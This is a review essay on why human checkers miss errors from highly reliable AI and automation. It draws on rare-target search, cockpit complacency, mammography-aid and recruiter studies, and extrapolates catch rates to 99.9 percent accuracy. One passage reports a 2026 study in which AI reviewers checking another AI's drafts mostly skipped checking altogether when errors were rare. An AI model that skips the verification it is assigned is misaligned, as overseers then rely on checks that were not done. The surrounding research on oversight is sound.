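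Dewis and colleagues suspected that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After one in four displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and on displays that contained a T, the 10 percent group reported more mind wandering than the 50 percent group. Once the statistical model included mind wandering, prevalence added little to its predictions.

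The researchers rightly stop short of concluding that mind wandering is the whole explanation. They did not assign anyone to daydream, so finding the task hard might have caused people both to daydream and to miss Ts. Mind wandering also went with more false alarms, whereas most studies find fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Perhaps daydreaming matters more in a dull task with no feedback, such as this one, than in the typical experiment. If so, it also matters for the clerk, whose task is dull and gives hardly any feedback.

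### How large the effect is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, from 1 to 30 percent, with one between 40 and 60 percent. The paper reports the difference as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations, so a g of 1 means a shift as large as the typical spread in the data.

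When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion became more conservative by a g of 1.80 (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14); psychologists commonly call 0.8 a large effect. Their ability to recognise targets, measured by d′, was about the same on average, with a difference of 0.13 and a confidence interval that included zero. The shift in criterion did not differ reliably between novices and professionals, or between medical images and simulated luggage.

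The estimate of 1.80 may be too high. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, as would happen if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a better explanation. They add that the range they predict for future studies, 0.10 to 3.50, is entirely on the conservative side. But they computed that range from published studies, and including any unpublished ones might have widened it. They also had to leave out more than half of about 140 eligible comparisons because the original publications did not report enough data. After so many experiments, the direction of the effect seems well established, but its size seems much less certain.

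Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2 to 5 percent of trials, and few went below 1 percent, partly because rarer targets take so long to test. At Fleck and Mitroff's pace, showing one person 20 targets at a prevalence of 0.1 percent would take about nineteen hours. Laboratory evidence is plentiful for an AI that is right 95 to 98 percent of the time, but researchers have had to use other kinds of evidence for one that is right 99.9 percent of the time.

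### Rarer than one in a thousand

Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analyzed about 200 million searches from a phone game in which players inspect images of luggage for illegal items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared in less than 0.15 percent of searches, and that players spotted these only 27 percent of the time. Players spotted items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches 92 percent of the time.

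Between these extremes, detection followed the logarithm of frequency. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that a logarithmic curve accounts for about 92 percent of the variation between items. On such a curve, detection falls by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency, whether from 10 percent to 1 percent or from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

In the meta-analysis, by contrast, the criterion shift grew roughly linearly with the gap between the two prevalences, by about 0.05 per percentage point. If that line continued to lower prevalences, a fall from 1 to 0.1 percent would widen the gap by less than one point and hardly change people's behaviour. But most of the pooled studies lie too close together to tell a straight line from a curve. The game data support a curve, and so does signal detection theory, because the odds that set the ideal criterion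 fall about tenfold with each tenfold fall in prevalence. The assumption that a checker's catch rate levels off once errors are rarer than 1 percent therefore rests on the weaker extrapolation.

The game is an imperfect substitute for checking an AI. Players have only points at stake, and nobody knows how much harder they would look for a real bomb. They have also had little chance to learn what the rarest items look like, which alone may make those items harder to recognise. Players searched for all 78 items at once, including the common ones, so the data resemble the mixed version of the 2005 experiment more than a search in which every target is rare.

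That last feature may make the game more relevant. Mitroff points out that up to 1 percent of mammograms show cancer, but that any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. An AI's mistakes also divide into rarer kinds. Suppose the insurer's older model gets 1 percent of entries wrong, in twenty equally common ways. Each kind of mistake then appears once in 2,000 entries, rare enough to count as ultra-rare in the game.

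### When rarity makes people see more

In the experiments described so far, people were more reluctant to report a target when it was rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the reverse in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, the researchers then lowered that share in steps to 6 percent. By the end, these participants called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while those who saw a constant mixture didn't change their judgments.

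The shift happened even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, and even when they offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening as threatening faces became rare. In another study, participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. Once unethical proposals became scarce, they rejected ambiguous ones that they would have let through before.

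The tasks differ in that a display either contains a tool or doesn't, whereas no fact settles where blue begins. Feedback also matters, as *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed. The researchers ran the dot experiment online, with blue dots falling from 50 to 10 percent, and told people whether each answer was right during only one half of the session. With feedback, people became more reluctant to say "blue", as in the baggage experiments. Without it, they became more willing to say it. Their d′ stayed about the same. The researchers got a similar result with shapes that ran from bumpy to rounded, although people who had the feedback half first stayed cautious afterwards.

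Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people know only their own answers. When they notice that they have often been saying "no", they may suspect that they have become too strict and start to say "yes" more readily. With feedback they also see their mistakes. When targets are rare, most of those mistakes are false alarms, because there are many more chances to make one than to miss a target, so people become stricter.

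The reverse effect is weaker in searches. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared letter searches at 80 and 20 percent prevalence. With feedback, people missed a larger share of the targets at 20 percent. Without feedback, their misses did not reliably change, but they raised more false alarms. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found only a slight reversal without feedback. In the meta-analysis, the criterion shift was almost one standard deviation larger with feedback after every answer than with no feedback. People who got no feedback still shifted in the same conservative direction, but less.

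### Checkers who never learn what they missed

People who check an AI's work mostly get no feedback. A clerk who approves an entry, for example, hears nothing more unless a customer complains. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that identity card checkers would not be needed if someone already knew the right answers. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies with constant feedback overstate the effect for many workplaces.

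Checkers of AI may still miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they get no feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their participants' miss rate tripled when targets were rare. They did tell participants before each set of displays whether targets would be common or rare, but a clerk whose employer advertises an AI as 99.9 percent accurate has also been told, in effect, that errors will be rare. Dewis and colleagues also found the effect without feedback. By contrast, Levari's participants broadened their idea of blue even when they knew that blue dots would become rarer. My guess is that knowing targets are rare makes people stricter when the target is a definite thing, such as a hammer, and has less effect when they have to decide where the category ends.

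Reluctance to report targets can also persist after the feedback that produced it ends. In the skin-lesion study, people who had completed a low-prevalence block with feedback stayed more conservative in the next block. An employer who trains checkers with feedback on a sample of a very accurate AI's output, where errors are naturally rare, may therefore teach them to miss errors before they start the job.

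Real workplaces also give one-sided feedback, which these experiments did not test. If the clerk objects to a correct entry, a colleague has to look into it and will probably tell the clerk, but usually nobody notices when the clerk approves a wrong one. By the reasoning of Lyu and colleagues, hearing about false alarms but not misses should push the clerk's criterion further in the strict direction than full feedback does. They note that the effects of intermittent feedback are unknown, and the effects of one-sided feedback seem at least as uncertain.

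The kind of error probably matters too. A wrong figure in a claim letter is like the hammer in the suitcase, and the danger is that the clerk misses it. Judging whether an AI's summary of a medical record is misleading, or its reply to a customer rude, is more like deciding where blue begins. As the AI improves, a reviewer of such text may start objecting to milder and milder faults. The catch rate and the number of objections would then look good, while the reviewer spent more and more time on text they would once have approved.

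## Experiments on monitoring reliable automation, and how far they extend past 99 percent accuracy

Another line of experiments, which grew out of worries about aircraft cockpits, is closer to the insurance clerk's job than the searches for tools and blue dots. A machine does the searching, and people only have to notice when it fails. But the machines in these experiments fail far more often than the insurer's AI, so using the results to predict how people will check an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time requires extrapolation.

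### Watching gauges in a flight simulator

Several of the experiments use versions of the same flight simulation, in which participants do three tasks at once on one screen. They keep a drifting marker on target with a joystick, switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watch four gauges whose pointers wobble around a midpoint. Sixteen times in ten minutes, a pointer shifts away from its midpoint, which represents a malfunction. An automated system usually detects the malfunction, shows a red light and corrects it. When the system misses one, a green "OK" light stays on, and the participant has ten seconds to press the right key. The system's reliability is the share of malfunctions that it detects.

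Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in four half-hour sessions. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group detected far fewer of the automation's failures than the alternating group.

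*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 people, gives more detail. In each ten-minute block, the automation detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 percent) at high reliability and 9 (56.25 percent) at low reliability. After the fourth block, people with alternating reliability caught more than 80 percent of the failures, while the detection rate of those with constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the alternating group.

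The experiment suggests that people miss failures because the automation's reliability stays constant, though writers on AI often take it as evidence that people miss failures because failures are rare. Among the people whose automation had constant reliability, those who saw two failures per block did about as well as those who saw seven. That comparison included fewer than 24 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but whether reliability stayed constant clearly mattered. The researchers explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. If they are right, the clerk would become complacent about any AI with a steady record, even a fairly poor one.

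Later experiments looked at systems that almost never fail. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman had people watch for a single failure and found that they monitored a highly reliable system less efficiently. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) describes two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The second tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) published the results. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, which kept getting worse as they gained experience with the system. People also did worse when the monitoring itself took more thought.

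Bailey and Scerbo found that people trusted the more reliable systems more and monitored them less well. It is less clear whether trust itself causes the poorer monitoring. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic for 90 minutes and reported every three minutes how much they trusted the automation. When students trusted it more than they usually did, they resolved more of the conflicts it had missed. In an earlier study by the same group, higher trust was associated with slower responses. A clerk's trust in the AI may therefore be a poor guide to how well the clerk is checking it.

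### The levels of reliability in these experiments

| Experiment | Reliability | Failures each person met | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992, constant reliability | 56.25% | 70 | Steering, fuel |
| | 87.5% | 20 | Steering, fuel |
| Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012) | 68.75% | 15 | Steering, fuel |
| | 75% | 12 | Steering, fuel |
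| | 87.5% | 6 | Steering, fuel |
| | 93.75% | 3 | Steering, fuel |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 80% | 6 | Accepting and handing over aircraft |
| Bailey and Scerbo, single-failure test | Highly reliable | 1 | Steering |

The figures for the 1992 experiment cover the 100 minutes before the researchers switched the automation off. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tested slightly higher reliability in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. Their 96 participants watched several displays at once, with automation reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent, under both high and low workload.

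These percentages also measure something different from an AI's accuracy. A reliability of 87.5 percent means that the automation misses one malfunction in eight, and most of the time there is no malfunction. Reliability is like the share of cancers that a screening AI finds, whereas the insurer's figure is the share of all entries that are right. Time between failures is easier to compare. At 87.5 percent reliability, the automation fails every five minutes on average. If it detected 99.9 percent of malfunctions, a participant would wait more than ten hours for a failure. The clerk, at thirty seconds per entry, would wait a little over eight hours for an error from an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent accuracy, the clerk would wait 50 minutes, ten times as long as participants in the 87.5 percent condition.

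In every experiment in the table, people had other work to do, and the effect may depend on this. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Merritt and colleagues, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, therefore suggest that complacency may appear only when manual and automated tasks compete for attention. They cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who noted that people favour their manual tasks and that this can be rational when the automation is very reliable. Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, which suggests that people had turned away their attention and not just their eyes.

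A clerk who only checks entries might therefore escape complacency, whereas a programmer who writes code as an agent works in another window probably would not. But people miss rare targets in laboratory searches even when searching is their only task, so removing the competing work would eliminate only one cause of missed errors.

### Four curves through the same data

Onnasch and colleagues provide the most useful data for extrapolation because they tested four levels of reliability in the same way. An alarm told participants that a gauge had gone wrong, but they had to find and reset it themselves. Each level had 13 engineering students, who worked for half an hour. They caught 75, 71, 58 and 51 percent of the malfunctions that the alarm missed, in order from the least to the most reliable alarm. Even so, the number of malfunctions missed by both the alarm and the student fell from about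 785 to 304 in every 10,000. Eye tracking showed that students with the two most reliable alarms looked at the gauges less and spent the time on steering.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the four catch rates. The data could therefore fit a flat curve, in which reliability has no effect, or several curves that fall as reliability rises. The table shows the predictions of four curves fitted to these rates.

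| Assumption about the catch rate | Catch rate at 99% | Catch rate at 99.9% | Failures left per 10,000 malfunctions at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability makes no difference | 69% | 69% | 3 |
| It falls in a straight line with the alarm's failure rate | 47% | 46% | 5 |
| It falls by the same number of points with each tenfold drop in failures | 23% | 0% | 10 |
| The odds of a catch shrink by the same factor with each tenfold drop | 23% | 6% | 9 |

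The last three curves all pass within three percentage points of every observed rate, but at 99.9 percent their predictions range from people catching none of the failures to catching nearly half. The third curve reaches zero when the alarm misses about one malfunction in 450 and gives impossible rates beyond that, which is a reason to prefer the fourth. The rate observed with the most reliable alarm matters most for the extrapolation and is also the least certain. It comes from 13 students who together caught 20 of 39 alarm failures, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 36 and 67 percent.

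The 1992 finding that the level of reliability made no difference supports the first curve, but Bailey and Scerbo's finding that realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring counts against it. The fourth curve seems the best guess, because an ideal checker's catch rate falls in much the same way and because detection in the phone game about luggage kept falling with the logarithm of frequency well below one in a hundred. However, the game involved searching, while the curve comes from monitoring gauges.

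The choice has less effect on how many failures remain. Even if people caught none of the failures at 99.9 percent accuracy, 10 per 10,000 malfunctions would remain, compared with 304 for the best alarm in the experiment.

Whether the check is worth paying for depends on the curve. At 12.5p of wages per entry and with no false alarms, checking an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time pays if each missed error costs more than about £180 under the first curve, £270 under the second and £2,000 under the fourth. It never pays under the third. If each missed error costs £50, as in the earlier example, the check doesn't pay under any of the curves. If each costs £500, the check pays under the first two curves but not the others, so an insurer would need to know which curve is right.

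### Why direct tests are scarce

An experimenter could settle the question by having people check an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time, but the arithmetic is discouraging. To estimate a catch rate to within 10 percentage points either way, with the usual 95 percent confidence, a researcher needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 errors.

The formula uses a catch rate of 50 percent, the rate that takes the most data to estimate precisely. To see 96 errors, participants would have to judge about 1,900 items if the system is 95 percent accurate, 9,600 if it is 99 percent accurate, and 96,000 if it is 99.9 percent accurate. Judging 96,000 items at thirty seconds each would take 800 hours.

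If 480 people split the work at 200 items each, each person would have about an 82 percent chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing no errors, so roughly 390 of them would contribute nothing to the estimate. The formula also treats the errors as independent, but one person's successive misses are likely to have the same cause, so a real study would need a larger sample. Even then, it would measure the catch rate at only one level of accuracy, and the argument from rarity requires comparing at least two.

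Showing each participant exactly one failure, as Molloy and Parasuraman did, avoids some of the waste, because 96 people then give 96 answers. If each person judges 200 items, the true error rate is 0.5 percent rather than 0.1 percent, but someone who has just seen 150 correct items in a row cannot tell the two rates apart. A single-failure experiment is therefore a fair test of how newcomers handle their first error from a much more accurate AI, but a weaker guide to how they handle later ones. The clerk, working full days with the better AI, meets about one error a day, and by the end of the first month has experience that a two-hour experiment cannot reproduce.

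A single answer from each person also shows little about how people differ. An average catch rate of 50 percent, for example, could mean that half the checkers read everything and the other half read nothing. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, recommend designing for the individual operator and taking several measurements of each one in real time.

Experiments with people in 2025 and 2026 mostly tested automation with reliability similar to the 80 percent that Griffiths and colleagues used. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) goes up to 98 percent accuracy, but with AI reviewers in place of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts written by another AI and was told how often the drafts contained an error. Looking something up counted as 3 minutes of work, and a missed error counted as 10 hours. When 2 percent of drafts contained an error, three in four of the AI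 reviewers checked nothing.

Skipping the full check was sensible at that rate. Nine lookups found every error but took 27 minutes, which saves time overall only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts are wrong. A single lookup found 32 percent of the errors. At an error rate of 2 percent, it would save 3.8 minutes on average and take 3, so the best choice was to make exactly one. The model rarely did this, and in 96 percent of all reviews it made either no lookups or nine. This result may not hold for people. If people also switch between checking everything and checking nothing, their catch rate would drop suddenly at some level of accuracy, and that level could not be predicted from any of the smooth curves.

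### From gauges to sentences

Even if experiments showed exactly how well people monitor gauges at every level of reliability, the results would need adjusting for people who read AI output. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that its pointer has moved off the midpoint. Parasuraman and Riley, reviewing studies of how people use automation, list salience among the factors that affect monitoring, along with workload and the automation's reliability and consistency. If an AI enters 1,400 instead of 4,100, the entry looks like any other, and the clerk can find the mistake only by comparing it with the letter.

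In longer tasks, even active checking may not expose the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected output but did not produce the evidence that would have revealed a silent defect, and they felt about equally confident whether or not they had caught the problem. A checker who looks at the wrong evidence will miss such errors however often the AI makes them, so the catch rate may start low and have less room to fall as the AI improves.

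The AI's answer can also mislead a checker who is looking at the evidence. In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, participants responded to alerts from a system that interpreted simulated tracings of a baby's heartbeat. In one condition the system issued a single wrong alert, and no participant rejected it. The gauge experiments don't test this effect, because a silent automated system recommends nothing beyond the green "OK" light.

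Other differences make the clerk's task easier. A participant in the simulator has ten seconds to notice a malfunction before the gauge resets, and may be steering during that time. An entry stays on the clerk's screen until the clerk approves it. The clerk may not always read it, but won't miss it by looking elsewhere, which is the most common way of missing a gauge.

Professionals may do better than the students in most of these studies, since they know the material and have more to lose. They can probably tell right entries from wrong ones more easily, which would help them catch more errors at any given error rate. It is less clear that their detection rate would fall any less as errors become rarer. Merritt and colleagues cite studies that found complacency in experts as well as novices, and in the meta-analysis of rare-target searches, the shift towards caution about reporting a target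 was about as large for professionals as for beginners.

Months of use could raise or lower the catch rate. Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse over three sessions, and in the 1992 experiment the gap between the two groups widened over two hours. If these trends continued, short experiments would overstate what checkers catch after a year. But a clerk could also learn that the AI makes most of its errors on handwritten letters and concentrate on those, whereas three failures in half an hour are too few to show such a pattern. Clerks can learn this only from errors they find out about, and they rarely hear about the ones they missed. People who supervise self-driving cars watch a very reliable system for months, but no experimenter controls how often the car fails.

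Participants in experiments also expect errors. Those in the 1992 study were told that the automation was not completely reliable, and most people who volunteer for a study of monitoring will guess that something will go wrong. Onnasch and colleagues found that students estimated the best alarm's reliability at 87 percent when it was nearly 94 percent. An employee who has read that the AI is 99.9 percent accurate has less reason to be suspicious, and this difference probably makes catch rates higher in the laboratory than at work.

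For the clerk, who checks one entry at a time with the letter alongside, these differences may well cancel out, and the catch rate could plausibly be somewhat above the fourth curve's 6 percent. Someone who reviews long AI-written reports between other tasks has a harder job, because the errors are harder to see, other work competes for attention, and the AI's version is already on the page. The gauge experiments are more likely to overestimate that reviewer's catch rate.

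## Experiments with decision aids that are sometimes wrong

Participants in the gauge experiments watched a machine that either fixed a fault or missed it. Medical AI often instead marks a possible cancer on a scan, and the person reading the scan has to decide whether to believe the mark and whether to look anywhere else. Several experiments have tested how well people do this, some with rare targets.

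### A red box on a mammogram

Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), pasted images of a tumour onto real mammograms and asked volunteers, who were not radiologists, whether each mammogram contained a cancer. The volunteers missed 0.7 percent of the cancers when half of the mammograms contained one, and 10.2 percent when 2 percent did, even though they could correct slips of the finger.

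Another 24 people did the same task with an aid that drew a red box on some images. They saw 5,000 mammograms, only 100 of which contained a cancer. The box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these, marked a different part of the breast in 20, and did not appear in the other 20. Boxes also appeared on about a quarter of the healthy mammograms. The researchers told participants that a cancer, if there was one, would probably be inside the box, but that the aid could be wrong.

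Later experiments used a harder task, in which people looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign, with and without the aid. The table shows the share of cancers that people missed. The last row is the average of the three rows above it, weighted by how often each situation occurred.

| | One kind of cancer, in 2% of images | Eight kinds of mass, in 4% of images | Eight kinds of mass, in 50% of images |
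|---|---|---|---|
| No aid in use | 10.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Aid in use, box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Aid in use, box elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% | 24.8% |
| Aid in use, no box on the image | 25.8% | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Aid in use, all cancers | 11.5% | 9.9% | 8.9% |

On the easier task, the aid did not reduce misses overall. People missed few of the cancers inside a box, but they missed a quarter of the cancers on mammograms without a box, two and a half times the rate of people who had no aid. Kunar and colleagues attributed this to over-reliance on the aid.

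An ideal checker would also miss more cancers on the unboxed mammograms, since only about 1 in 190 of them contained one, compared with 1 in 50 overall. But a stricter criterion should produce fewer false alarms. Instead, people reported a cancer on 2.0 percent of the healthy unboxed images, compared with 0.2 percent of healthy images when there was no aid. They also answered faster with the aid, in about 0.67 seconds instead of 0.93. They were probably looking less carefully as well as being more cautious. However, the people with the aid worked through five times as many images, and boredom could have had a similar effect.

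The aid in this experiment boxed only 60 percent of the cancers. A better one might box 95 percent and fail only by drawing no box. If people still missed 5.6 percent of the boxed cancers and 25.8 percent of the others, they would miss 6.6 percent in total. Even if they missed every unboxed cancer, the total would be 10.3 percent, about the same as with no aid, so a good enough aid can make up for a checker who never looks outside the boxes.

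On the harder task with rare masses, the aid cut the share of cancers missed from 20 to about 10 percent. But people also reported a mass on about 36 percent of healthy images, up from 13 percent. Roughly calculated from these averages, d′ was about 1.7 with the aid and 2.0 without, so people probably found more cancers because they were more willing to report a mass, not because they saw masses better. The extra false alarms may be due more to that group of volunteers than to the aid, since a new group using the same aid raised false alarms on only about 8 percent of healthy images when half of the images had masses.

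When people had the aid and eight masses to look for, they missed about a quarter of the cancers outside the box, and it made no reliable difference whether masses were rare or common. This does not follow from the argument from rarity, and it suggests that relying on an aid can cause misses even when there is plenty to find. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people who must remember many kinds of mass find it easier to trust the box than to search for each kind.

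People also correctly identified only 60 percent of the cancers they noticed outside the box, compared with 74 percent when there was no box. Counting the cancers they missed, they found and correctly identified fewer than half of those the aid had boxed wrongly.

### The wording of the message

Some newer systems give a verdict on the whole image instead of marking a spot. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested whether people would rely less on an aid that did not mark the image. Across four experiments, 152 volunteers each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so it was right two-thirds of the time.

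In two of the experiments, a message appeared only when the aid suspected a cancer: "Cancer Present" in one and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the remaining two, every image had a message, and those the aid did not flag were marked "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

People still missed more of the cancers that the aid had not flagged than of those it had. This gap was larger when every image carried a message, and people also missed more cancers overall. A reader who sees no message may take that as a reason to look for themselves, whereas "Cancer Absent" gives them an answer. The insurer's AI enters an amount for every letter, so the clerk's situation is closer to that of people who saw a message on every image.

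The gap was also larger with the definite wording than with "Cancer Likely", but the system with the fewest misses overall used the definite wording, showing "Cancer Present" only on suspicious images. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this, though people may have second-guessed the aid. The difference between flagged and unflagged cases is therefore a poor guide to which design leaves the fewest errors. All four groups had an aid, so the experiments can't show whether any of these messages was better than none.

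How an employer describes the aid may matter too. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier work in which people searched more thoroughly after hearing that the aid was less accurate. They also cite a study in which people found the most cancers when the cue appeared only after they had searched unaided.

### Alerts that are mostly false

Jeremy Wolfe's group at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston has tested the effect of rarity on an aid that gives its answer only after the person has decided. *Project 3 Example*, Mass General Brigham's registration of one of these experiments, describes the method. People see a group of coloured shapes and judge from the predominant colour whether the "case" is bad. Since the shapes need no medical knowledge, the researchers can set the simulated AI's ability exactly, at a d′ of 2.2. In the "second reader" arrangement, the AI gives its answer only if it differs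 from the person's, and the person can then keep or change their answer.

In two earlier experiments by the group, people did better with this second reader than alone when half of the cases were bad, but significantly worse when 10 percent were. The registered prediction was that a second reader helps less when bad cases are rare, because few of its alerts are then right.

The registered settings imply that the AI flags 73 percent of bad cases and 5.5 percent of good ones. Suppose the person is as able and as cautious as the AI but makes mistakes independently of it. The alerts that matter most are those where the AI flags a case the person has passed. If half of all cases are bad, 79 percent of these alerts are right. That share falls to 30 percent if 10 percent of cases are bad, and to less than 4 percent if 1 percent are bad.

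This doesn't explain why people did worse with the AI than alone, since an ideal checker could ignore every alert and lose nothing. Perhaps they changed correct answers after a false alert, or took less care over their first answer because they expected the AI to catch mistakes. A different setting might have helped. At 10 percent prevalence, an AI set to maximize accuracy would flag a case only on stronger evidence than this one did. About half of its alerts on passed cases would then be correct, but it would find only 54 percent of the bad cases.

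The new experiment was designed to test 12 people at prevalences of 10, 33, 67 and 90 percent. The registry lists it as completed, but Wolfe's group does not appear to have published the result. If the prediction holds, it also bears on the popular idea of having a second AI warn checkers about suspicious items. If the insurer gave the clerk a warning system with the ability and settings of Wolfe's simulated AI, and the main AI erred on 0.1 percent of entries, only about one warning in 76 would point to a real error.

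### Ten screening readers and the cancers an AI missed

Volunteers who look at shapes or pasted tumours have little at stake. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten people who read mammograms for the National Health Service's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's commercial system, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a 0-to-100 scale of suspicion. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

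Of the 60 cases, 40 had cancer, and the AI had found 26 of these and missed 14. The other 20 were healthy, but the AI had wrongly marked 14 of them. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent (10 cancers) without AI to 39 percent (between 5 and 6) with it.

Surprisingly, the AI's false alarms helped readers. Working alone, readers correctly passed 21 percent of the healthy cases that the AI marked as suspicious, and they passed 39 percent when they saw its marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper, describes one healthy mammogram on which the AI marked two regions with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, and two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

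Both results are consistent with readers simply becoming more reluctant to call women back for tests. The AI may have caused this shift, but everyone read without AI first, so their behavior might have changed in the second round for some other reason. A group that read in the opposite order would have revealed this.

The eye tracking modestly supports the idea that readers looked less thoroughly. On the cancers the AI missed, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, though the conference abstract reports this for the AI's false alarms and AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. Changes of about 5 percent seem too small to explain a drop of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. It seems more likely that readers looked at many of these cancers and decided they were harmless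 because the AI had not marked them.

The researchers suggest that vendors should set their systems to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false alarms. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* supports this advice. In that study, a radiologist read each case after either an AI or another radiologist. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 83.6 percent and correctly cleared 71.5 percent of healthy women. After the radiologist's check, sensitivity was 85.2 percent and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 79.5 percent. The check removed many false alarms but found few of the cancers that the AI had missed. However, Taib's readers took longer on cases with more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for cases with none and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. If Wolfe's group is right, readers in ordinary screening, where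 nearly all marks are false, might also begin to dismiss the true ones.

Taib and colleagues deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes in their test set. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and 23 percent of the cases were cancers it had missed, compared with 0.04 percent in the earlier example of 10,000 screened women. The experiment therefore shows that an AI's misses can mislead experienced readers, but not how often readers catch such misses when they are rare.

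Radiologists also read such test sets differently from ordinary mammograms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the radiologists who originally screened 758 women flagged 34 percent of them as suspicious. When other radiologists read the same examinations in a study where half of the women had cancer, they flagged 59 percent without AI and 46 percent with it. Their sensitivity was 84 percent without AI and 78 percent with it, compared with 64 percent for the original screeners.

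This affects both of Taib's figures. Readers working alone would probably score below 71 percent at work, so part of the drop may be the loss of extra vigilance that the experiment created. The 39 percent may also be too high, because readers who meet an AI error in almost every second case have good reason to keep looking. Large screening trials, where AI errors are as rare as in practice, are needed to find out how much of the difference remains.

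### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Kunar, Wolfe and Taib each kept the quality of the aid fixed, so their experiments could not test whether a better aid makes people check less well. Dell'Acqua varied the aid's quality in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters.

Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job, deciding from each résumé whether the applicant was good enough at maths to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. One group worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent, or always. Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their AI was, and they practised with it on eight applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to click on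 parts of a résumé to see them, so he could measure effort by clicks as well as time.

Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent less time and effort on each résumé than those with the 75 percent AI, were more likely to follow its recommendations, and were less accurate. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues with the stronger AI.

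Popular accounts present this as proof that better AI makes people's decisions worse. Ethan Mollick writes in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with lower-quality AI "or no AI at all", and Big Think published much the same account. In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) checked the claim against the paper's results and found much smaller differences.

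| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

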